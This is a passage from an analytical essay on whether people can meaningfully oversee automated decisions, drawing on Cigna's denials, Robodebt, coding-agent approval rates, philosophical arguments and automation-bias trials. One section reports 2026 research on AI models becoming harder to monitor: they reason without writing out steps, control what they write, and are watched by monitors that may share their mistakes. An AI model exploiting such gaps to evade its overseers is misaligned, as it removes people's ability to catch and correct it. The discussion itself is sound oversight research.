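The argument works best where anyone can submit as much as they like. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's number, and that the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. There is also some evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid on average. The benefits office is in a better position than a patent office, because it controls its own cut-off and the number of claimants is unlikely to grow by 30% every year.

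### Why queues form before the hours run out

An office with exactly enough reviewer hours to handle its cases will still have a queue, because cases arrive unevenly. The simplest model has one reviewer who completes four cases an hour on average. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution.

Let λ be the average number of arrivals an hour, μ the number of cases the reviewer can complete an hour, and T the average time from a case's arrival to its completion. If λ cases arrive each hour and each stays for T hours, there are on average λT cases in the office at any moment. A new case has to wait for all of them and then for its own review, and each takes 1/μ hours on average. So

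T = (λT + 1) / μ

and rearranging gives

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to complete a case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours |
| 4 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

At 3.8 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle 5% of the time, yet a case that needs 15 minutes of attention takes five hours. This is because the reviewer can't use a quiet half-hour in the morning to work through cases that arrive in an afternoon rush.

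Large teams that share one queue cope better, because somebody is usually about to become free. But the 84 reviewers in the benefits office would have 504 hours a day for 500 hours of work, leaving only four to spare. If one reviewer is off sick, the office has 498 hours and falls behind by eight claims a day. If the system flags 2,200 claims on a single day, 46 hours of work are left over, and the office needs more than eleven working days to catch up. A manager who wants short queues and careful reviews has to pay reviewers to be idle some of the time. This is hard to defend in a budget meeting, whereas letting everyone read a little faster adds no cost to the accounts.

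### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna reduced L almost to zero. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, examined internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

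At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours.

Cigna called the claim that its doctors rejected cases without examining them "incorrect", and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The records measure time, so they do not show how many refusals were wrong, but at least one was. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden, a doctor himself, kept appealing, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

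Former executives told ProPublica that before this system, an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. Once refusing a claim took about a second, Cigna could refuse small claims without anyone examining them, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

The reviews were not urgent enough to justify their speed. Cigna pointed out in its defence that they took place after patients had received care, so a slower review would have delayed payment but not treatment.

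Delay does more harm when an insurer has to approve treatment in advance. A later ProPublica article, republished by the campaign group PNHP, described Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for each of these decisions and four and a half for hospital discharges. Doctors complained that they could not do the job well in four minutes. But patients also suffer when their requests wait, so an insurer that gives doctors more time per request also needs more doctors.

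### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency also removed a staff check, in a scheme the press called Robodebt. The agency had compared people's declared earnings with tax records since 1991. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe how the comparison worked before and after automation in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. They worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the Australian government.

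In the manual process, a compliance officer looked into each discrepancy and asked the person for payslips. If these did not settle the matter, the officer usually used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then typed in the earnings for each fortnight. The agency could handle only about 20,000 cases a year this way. The automated system launched nationally in 2016 and sent about 20,000 letters a week. The agency expected to make around 783,000 assessments in the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times as many as before.

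The agency passed much of the work on to the people it was investigating. They now had to find and enter their own payslips, sometimes from six years earlier, which nobody had warned them to keep. Some former claimants had moved and never received the letter. If a person did not provide the figures, the system took their annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. The old guidelines had allowed officers to do this only after trying every other way of finding out what the person had earned.

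Averaging income over a year can make someone who reported it honestly appear to owe a debt. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The tax office has a record of A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system therefore flags A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits, and she is asked to prove otherwise.

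According to Meers and colleagues, the decision to accept averages was fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale, because officers no longer had to step in to get payroll data. They also repeated the Ombudsman's finding that the debts were accurate on the information the agency had at the time. But in September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The government then cancelled the debts based on averaging and refunded any payments. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, concluded that the scheme had been flawed from the start and that its results were often inaccurate.

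The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for ministers. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation, which is another reason to discount the Ombudsman's early reassurance.

AAP, an Australian news agency, reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). SBS, a public broadcaster, puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, an average of A$3,800 each. Some have asked for an individual assessment of the harm they suffered, and the law firm running the settlement expects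 to start paying these claimants in mid-2028. People will therefore be examining these cases one at a time more than a decade after the scheme began.

Under Robodebt, the agency lowered its standard of evidence at the same time as it removed staff, so the case does not show the effect of removing staff alone. An officer who relied on averages would have made the same mistakes more slowly. But the two changes depended on each other, because getting fortnightly payroll data was the slow part of the officers' work. The agency also had little need to hurry, since it had paid out most of the money years earlier and waiting for an employer's records would have harmed nobody.

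### When AI agents produce more than people can review

Software companies have begun to face the same problem. AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a person approves each change before it goes live. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares G, the rate at which agents generate decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can properly verify them. A company can increase G by running more agents at once, but H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

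They describe a responsibility vacuum as a situation where a decision has taken effect, but nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. In symbols, for a decision D and any person or organisation E:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ¬∃E [Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D)]

A responsibility vacuum is a narrower idea than a responsibility gap. Even if a competent programmer could understand every change in ten minutes, a vacuum would still appear once there were too many changes for anyone to spend that long on each. The records would look normal because they show a named person approving every change, whether or not that person read it.

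Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes the responsibility vacuum worse. A reviewer who is short of time looks at whatever is quickest to check, and test results are much quicker to check than code, so the reviewer reads less of the code as the number of passing tests grows. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that tests catch errors, so a company that mainly wants fewer faults may still want them, but the tests do not improve the reviewer's understanding of what they are approving.

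They see three options. A company can limit its agents to what people can verify, and lose much of the speed. It can make somebody responsible for whole batches of changes or for the system, and accept that individual mistakes will get through. Or it can let the system act on its own authority and accept liability as an organisation.

The paper is a conceptual model and contains no measurements. Its most doubtful claim is that review collapses altogether once G passes some multiple of H. The benefits office is a counterexample, because it could spend its 60 hours on 240 claims and have reviewers who could properly answer for them. Review collapses only if the reviewers must spread their time over all 2,000 claims to sign every one. Romanchuk and Bondar do assume that every decision needs its own approval and that managers prefer speed to depth. Many companies probably work this way, but they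 could choose not to.

Other work from 2026 describes the same problem without measuring it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, raises the concern that oversight could become saturated faster than people can intervene. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) looks at companies that use AI to do AI research and defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight this research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more experiments and code than people can review, or narrow it by freeing researchers from routine work and leaving detailed logs. The paper proposes that companies track measures such as how researchers divide their time, which would help show which effect is larger.

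Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it acts. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that approval can become a habit, but notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. As with the benefits reviewer who confirms 98% of flags, we can't tell from the approval rate whether users are careless or have little to object to.

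Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without interruption, ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes). If permission requests caused the whole difference, they would be reducing other users' output by a fifth. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose auto mode may be more productive anyway or have simpler tasks. More pull requests also do not necessarily mean more useful software, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer sessions.

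An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, tracked how people's use of agents changes with experience. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share passes 40% by the time users reach about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from in the loop to on the loop, approving fewer actions beforehand and intervening more often while the agent works. This saves them time, but the latency inequality then applies to them too, and an interruption only helps if it comes before the agent does something they cannot undo.

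## Why did Matthias and Mittelstadt et al. doubt that meaningful oversight is possible?

A person who can interrupt a machine must also know when to do it and act quickly enough. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that for a growing class of machines, nobody can meet both conditions. He started from the operating manual, which tells the operator how the machine will behave in normal use and so transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that. This arrangement doesn't work for a machine that learns, because nobody can write a manual for behaviour it has not yet acquired.

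### How the programmer loses control

Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes ordinary code can inspect every statement and explain what it does. An expert system, which draws conclusions from a store of facts and rules, may apply its rules in an order the programmer did not foresee, but people can still read and correct them. In a neural network, the knowledge is spread over a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only run test cases and observe the outputs.

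Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so the programmer has to permit errors. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program itself. When a program runs far from its creator, as on a spacecraft, the creator may not hear about a fault until much later.

Part of the control that the programmer loses passes to the machine's surroundings. Matthias's example is a 90-floor office tower with 16 elevators run by learning software. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software learns to leave idle elevators waiting there, and it has to adapt again when the conference ends. If it then leaves an important executive stranded on that floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money, the manufacturer can answer that the software had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, which nobody at the factory could predict. Even a mathematical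 proof that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average would not rule out some terrible waits along the way.

Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm does not immediately threaten the patient's life, but it can cause great distress and expense. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who chose the less dangerous kind of error and worked on a machine whose limits were known.

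Matthias rejects in a footnote the obvious remedy of having a pathologist check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The program exists for places such as poor rural areas where no experienced pathologist is available, and if a human expert could control every machine, nobody would need the machines.

The footnote assumes that the machine is only useful as a replacement for the expert. Suppose 1,000 patients are tested and 50 have cancer. The program flags all 50 and a tenth of the 950 healthy patients, or 145 in total. A pathologist who reads only the flagged slides reads 145 instead of 1,000, and can catch the false alarms, which are the errors the designers chose to allow. Since a false alarm is not an emergency, a village clinic could send the flagged slides to a city and wait a few days. But the footnote is right that the program saves no labour if the pathologist has to read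 all 1,000 slides anyway.

Matthias concludes that supervision by a human expert is increasingly impossible "either in principle or for economic reasons". He gives two grounds. The machine may have an informational advantage over its operator, as he thinks car navigation computers and radar-based flight control do. It may also work too fast, with too many variables, for a person to control it in real time, as with the elevators or the computer that controls a nuclear power plant. He puts the rural cancer program under informational advantage. This is a little odd, because the obstacle there is economic: plenty of pathologists could read the slide, but they live elsewhere.

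Matthias does not infer that people should stop using such machines. In his view, tasks like traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify, and most citizens would not accept leaving them undone. He concludes that society has to live with harms that nobody can fairly be blamed for. This argument is less convincing for some uses. Australia's welfare agency had checked earnings by hand for years before Robodebt, so it could have managed without the automated system.

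### From supervising a machine to meaningful oversight

Matthias was writing about the supervision of an operating machine. Twelve years later, *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt et al., 2016) quoted his two grounds and applied them to meaningful oversight of algorithmic decisions in general. The article is a review from the Oxford Internet Institute that sorts the ethical problems of algorithms into six groups, such as unfair outcomes and evidence that nobody can scrutinise.

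A manufacturer that goes through a month of elevator logs, finds the half-hour wait in the office tower and changes the software is overseeing its elevators, although none of its staff supervised them while they ran. Matthias's sentence allows for this kind of oversight, but the 2016 version seems to rule it out.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also call the problem one of opacity, although the reasons they quote are about information and speed. Matthias does discuss opacity, but he uses it to explain how programmers lose control.

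The sentence, read alone, makes the review sound more pessimistic than it is. Mittelstadt and colleagues go on to distinguish oversight that is technically infeasible from oversight that faces practical barriers. The benefits office faces a practical barrier, because it would need 84 reviewers and has ten. They later say only that oversight "may" be impossible, and they conclude that all the challenges they have mapped are addressable in principle. I think the fairest reading is that the stronger sentence describes particular systems as they stood in 2016, because otherwise it is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

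The two papers contain the material for three separate arguments, from information, from speed and from opacity.

### Informational advantage

1. To supervise a machine's decision, a person must be able to tell whether it is wrong.
2. A person can tell this only with at least as much relevant information as the machine has.
3. Some machines have relevant information that their operators lack.
4. So the operators cannot supervise those machines' decisions.

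The second premise is not true in general, because people routinely oversee experts who know more than they do. A hospital board with no surgeons on it can compare the death rates of its surgeons' patients with those at other hospitals, and patients ask for second opinions. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Someone who would struggle to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 is right.

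A footnote in Matthias's own paper gives a reason to doubt the premise. He remarks that we cannot look into other people's heads, so societies invented examinations and psychological tests to find out indirectly what others know and intend. He is comparing these tests with the testing of neural networks, but his remark also shows that people can decide which experts to trust without direct access to what those experts know.

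Some of these methods, such as getting a second opinion, work less well on machines. If two doctors each miss 5% of tumours and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 0.25%. If a program misses 5%, a second copy of it will miss the same tumours, so the two together still miss 5%. A second opinion helps only if it comes from a person or program that makes different mistakes.

Matthias gives car navigation as an example of a machine that nobody can supervise, whereas Singapore's data protection commission uses it as its everyday example of a human on the loop. Each is right about some errors. A driver can see that the road ahead is flooded, but cannot tell that another route would have been four minutes faster. To supervise the machine, the driver needs, before the harm is done, some independent evidence that it is wrong. That evidence can be much less than all the information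 the machine has. A pilot landing in fog by radar has such evidence only if there is a second instrument.

With the second premise corrected, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that people cannot catch errors of which they have no independent sign. That can still be a serious limit, for example when a program finds patterns in scans that are too faint for any radiologist to see. In the benefits office, however, the office itself created most of the machine's advantage. Somebody designed the screen to show the reviewer only a name and a score, even though the reviewer can open the rest of the file with one click.

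### Speed

1. To supervise a machine, a person must be able to correct each of its actions before it takes effect.
2. Some machines act too fast, or on too many variables at once, for anybody to do this.
3. So nobody can supervise those machines.

The second premise of this argument is plainly true, as Knight Capital's 1,500 trades a second show. The first is doubtful because it limits supervision to real-time control, which is only one kind.

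Matthias's own elevators are a counterexample. The software decides quickly, and nobody could direct 16 elevators by hand as well as it does, but the harm in this case developed slowly enough for a person to intervene. The executive waited for half an hour, so an alarm after five minutes would have left the building manager 25 minutes to send an elevator up.

He also discusses a vehicle on Mars, where a radio signal from Earth takes 20 minutes to arrive. A technician on Earth cannot steer it around a hole, but mission managers can choose which area it explores, forbid it to climb steep slopes, and have it stop and wait for instructions when it meets unfamiliar ground.

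Rules set in advance cover only the failures somebody thought of. A vehicle that learns about terrain from its own experience may drive onto a crust of sand that looks just like the firm ground it crossed yesterday. Correcting mistakes afterwards works tolerably well for a suspended payment, if the family gets the money back soon, but it cannot undo a fatal crash.

Slowing a machine down would do little to solve the "too many variables" problem in the second premise. A power plant running at a tenth of the pace would still produce more readings than anybody could follow. Operators can watch a few summary measures, such as temperature and pressure, but they will miss whatever the summaries leave out.

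Matthias could reply that none of this gives anyone control over the particular action that caused the damage. The people who set the slope limit did not drive the vehicle into the hole, and he thinks it is unjust to blame people for what they could not sufficiently control. This is a good defence of what he wrote in 2004, but it does not support the broader claim Mittelstadt et al. made in 2016, because setting limits, watching for slow harms and correcting the software are all forms of oversight, and people can do them well or badly.

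### Opacity

1. Meaningful oversight of a decision requires understanding how the system reached it.
2. Nobody can understand how some learning systems reach their decisions.
3. So nobody can meaningfully oversee those decisions.

Opacity and speed are separate problems. Knight's faulty code was an ordinary program, and investigators later explained exactly what it had done, but it ran too fast for people to control. If a neural network took all night to score one benefit claim, the reviewer would have plenty of time but still not know where the score came from. An organisation that treats every oversight problem as opacity may therefore spend money on explanations when it needs an automatic limit.

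Whether the first premise is true depends on what the oversight is for. If the benefits office wants to know how often its system is wrong, it can investigate a random sample of flags and count the mistakes without knowing how the system works. But that count doesn't explain why a particular claimant's payments stopped. Whoever gives the explanation that the GDPR requires has to understand how the system treated that claim.

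Even for the first purpose, tests can miss things. Matthias points out that people can't see what information a neural network contains or, more importantly in his view, what is missing from it. The fraud system might never have learned, for example, that fruit pickers earn most of their year's wages in one summer. If the office's sample included no fruit pickers, the system would pass the test and then flag them every autumn. An engineer reading the rules of an old-fashioned expert system might have noticed that none covered seasonal work. If the system keeps learning after the test, the results also describe only an earlier version of it.

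The second premise covers fewer systems than it seems to. SCHUFA's credit scores were opaque to borrowers because the agency kept its method secret. A fixed formula with a dozen inputs is not hard for a specialist to understand. The premise is about large learned models, and whether it is true of them depends on how well researchers can currently explain how they work.

### Is a good record enough?

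Matthias argues in another footnote that if an organisation cannot foresee each decision a machine makes, offering statistics about its performance does not resolve the question of responsibility. Even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best possible performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors.

Matthias is right that an average can hide the error that matters. In a building with 3,600 elevator trips a day, one half-hour wait adds only half a second to the average. A good overall figure is also little comfort to the people affected by the errors. If 97% of the benefits office's 2,000 daily flags were correct, 60 claimants would still be wrongly flagged each day, and they could not use the percentage to work out who should answer for the mistake.

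But people can be responsible for a decision without being able to guarantee its outcome. A surgeon who knows that 3% of patients develop a serious complication can't predict which ones will, but is still responsible for the decision to operate, for warning the patient and for doing the work carefully. Knowing the error rate makes people more responsible, because they can no longer claim that they didn't expect mistakes. If an office knows it will wrongly stop 60 payments a day and goes ahead anyway, it has chosen to accept those mistakes.

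Matthias partly concedes this in his other footnotes. He says the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He also says the designers of the cancer program deliberately shifted its errors towards false alarms. If so, they controlled the number of false alarms, even though they could not know which patients would get them. Others can ask them to defend that choice.

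So statistics can help to settle who is answerable for a policy of accepting a certain number of errors, but they don't settle whether anybody is to blame for a particular error. Philosophers have argued about that ever since. For a claimant who has lost a month's rent, it may matter more that somebody has a duty to correct the error, and that duty does not depend on blame.

### The Oxford group's second look

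In 2021, the group behind the 2016 review published an update under the same main title, *The Ethics of Algorithms*. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues searched for work published between November 2016 and March 2020, found 4,891 papers and reviewed 118 of them in full. They kept the six groups of problems but did not repeat the claim that meaningful oversight is impossible.

In Tsamados and colleagues' account, opacity looks more like several problems with different remedies. Some models are too big for a human mind to interpret. But people also struggle because they lack good tools for following large amounts of code and data, because the code is badly organised, or because the developers keep changing it. Tsamados and colleagues add that a developer who cannot follow every step inside a model can still change its training settings and test how the outputs respond.

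They recommend testing and auditing, which they call promising but still young. They also recommend documentation modelled on the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet describing its test results and proper use. They do not recommend maximum transparency, because too much information can overwhelm the people it is supposed to help, and some people can use it to game the system.

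They also worry that companies benefit when everyone believes a system is beyond understanding. One of the works they review warns that companies may build complicated systems to avoid responsibility. Another describes "agency laundering", or distancing oneself from a suspect action by blaming an algorithm. Its example is Facebook, where reporters found that advertisers could target an openly antisemitic category of users. Facebook said that algorithms had created the category from what users typed into their profiles, and that it had never intended this. If the law accepted the impossibility of oversight as an excuse, companies would have a good reason to build systems that nobody could oversee.

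The update reports a proposal that organisations should be responsible for their algorithms, however opaque. It calls it unrealistic to expect a single oversight body to do the whole job. Floridi, who co-wrote both reviews, goes further and would hold everyone who causally contributed to a harm fully responsible unless there is reason to make an exception. The purpose would be to correct mistakes and improve the system, and nobody would need to show that the harm was intended.

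This establishes who has to answer for a mistake, but it does not help people notice one. The benefits office could accept full responsibility for its system and still not know which of the day's flags were mistaken. Matthias's doubts were largely about detecting such errors, and the update addresses them only to the extent that testing and auditing work.

### How much can people see inside a model in 2026?

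The opacity argument has become easier to test, because researchers now have two partial views into large language models. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that this method misses some misbehaviour, as all known methods do, and that it might not last.

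Their warning is proving correct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines leading models before release and tracks how monitorable they are, meaning how well overseers can catch a model doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

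One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing out their steps, and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability, while later stages of training could increase the second. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

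The other view comes from interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model. The large companies have lowered their ambitions for this work. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, partly because inspecting a model's internals becomes more urgent as its written reasoning reveals less.

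Some researchers have meanwhile become more hopeful about the basic science. Many had thought that individual neurons, the small units of a network, were too tangled to understand because they mixed unrelated concepts. In one well-known image model, for example, a neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the second part of their study, neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours in altered models, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for that job.

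People can now read parts of a neural network, whereas Matthias believed in 2004 that they could only test one from outside. But a claimant needs to know why the system flagged their claim, and the answer may involve thousands of neurons acting together. Someone could understand each of those neurons and still be unable to explain the decision.

People do not do most of this reading themselves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. Such a monitor can keep up with a fast machine, which answers much of Matthias's argument from speed. It is less of an answer to his argument from information, because the people in charge must now judge whether the monitor is right, and a monitor that resembles the model it watches may make the same mistakes.

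## How well do human overseers catch a machine's mistakes?

Anyone who oversees a machine has to recognise wrong outputs, even when that machine's job is to monitor another one. For decades, researchers have measured how well people do this, first in cockpits and control rooms and later in hospitals and courts. Most of the software they studied is now out of date, but people have changed less, and two papers from autumn 2026 report much the same weaknesses as the older work.

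### Why people miss mistakes

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when a benefits reviewer confirms a flag even though the claimant's payslips, open on the screen, show it is wrong. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Green (2022) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that training can weaken this bias but does not remove it.

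A machine's mistakes can mislead experienced overseers too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals.

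People also find it hard to stay alert when mistakes are rare. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. She pointed out that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. If one in 1,000 flags were wrong, a benefits reviewer who handled 200 a day would see about one mistake a week, and checking the other 999 flags carefully would change nothing.

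Operators also have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally. This takes more skill than usual, but they have had little practice because the machine does the routine work.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skill can fade quickly. Four centres had started using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in about 22% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found adenomas by themselves, which is not quite the same as how well they would notice the AI's mistakes.

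Even an alert and practised reviewer will miss a mistake if they have no independent sign of it, as in the argument from informational advantage.

### Forty-eight doctors and a failing machine

Several of these weaknesses appeared together in a randomised trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were more experienced.

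Each participant listened to 40 recorded heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited the recommendations by hand to make it seem to break down. Nine of the first ten recommendations were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten. In that last block, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra hint that something was wrong.

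When the machine was right 90% of the time, the participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In the last block, the machine was always wrong and the participants were right 58% of the time. They must have overruled it often, but half the recordings in each block were abnormal, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Anyone who realised that the machine was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its recommendations.

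Few participants realised that the system had changed. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The trial also tested the popular remedy of making people form their own view first. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Their first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, even when the picture did not match the sound. The researchers had predicted that this group would do better, but in the last block 52% of its final answers were right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation from the start.

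Participants in this group also became less sure of their first answers as the trial went on, although those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that a machine advertised as 96% accurate led people to doubt themselves rather than the machine.

The trial has clear limits. Doctors normally see the patient as well as hear the heart, few real systems fail this fast or this completely, and ten recordings per block gave people little time to notice a change. But the result does not depend on how good AI was when the trial ran in 2023 and 2024, because the researchers wrote the mistakes themselves.

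The paper proposes two standards for successful oversight. A person and a machine together should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. These participants did not meet the first standard while the machine was working well, or the second once it started to fail.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

Many American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant released before trial is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Supporters of the scores often say that judges can recognise and disregard a bad score.

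Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether 554 members of the public could do this. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each had broken the terms of release. Some of them also saw a risk score. Every estimate earned a reward of

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. An estimate of 50% therefore earns 0.75 whatever happens.

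People averaged 0.756 without the risk score and 0.786 with it. Relying on the score alone would have earned 0.807, so users lost some of its benefit by departing from it. The most confident users tended to do worst. Users' opinions of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its accuracy on the cases they saw. They raised the risk above the score more often for black defendants (30%) than for white defendants (22%).

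Green and Chen ran a second set of experiments, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, to find ways to help people use a score better. They asked 1,156 people about defendants and 732 about loan applicants. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score did not improve people's estimates. Telling people the real outcome after each case made them less accurate, because many began to give estimates of 0% or 100%.

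People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. In estimates about defendants, they averaged 0.782, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the score immediately and 0.750 for people who never saw it. The score alone averaged 0.803, higher than all three groups.

The two machines were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the heart-sound trial. Green and Chen's score did better than the participants throughout, so people did better in the conditions where they followed it more often. They also seem to have learned from comparing it with their own estimates, since their first estimates were better than those of people who never saw a score. Deciding first can therefore help people learn from good advice, but the heart-sound trial suggests that it does not help them notice when the advice becomes bad. Even in Green and Chen's experiments,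 the people who decided first tended to rate the score as more accurate when it had done worse. Schlicker and colleagues think deciding first may still be worth the extra time, because it could keep doctors' skills from fading.

The differences between Green and Chen's groups are small, partly because it is hard to predict what a defendant will do. About 32% of the defendants in the second study broke the terms of their release. Answering 30% every time would have averaged 0.78, as good as the best group. These experiments are therefore better evidence about amateurs using a weak risk score than about experts using a strong one.

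Experts sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart ultrasounds with and without AI advice. Their accuracy generally rose with their willingness to accept the advice, and two of them improved significantly. The average gain across all five was too small to rule out chance.

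### When corrections make things worse

A reviewer who regularly corrects mistakes can still make the results worse overall, because some overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office rejects 80% of the machine's wrong flags but also 10% of the right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 flags as the machine becomes more accurate and the reviewer's two rates stay the same.

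| Wrong flags before review | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 101 |

The review prevents 80 mistakes with the worst machine but increases the number of mistakes from ten to 101 with the best. Even with the best machine, the reviewer can point to eight honest families whose payments they saved.

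In general, let e be the share of flags that are wrong, r the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of right flags that the reviewer rejects. Review reduces the number of mistakes when

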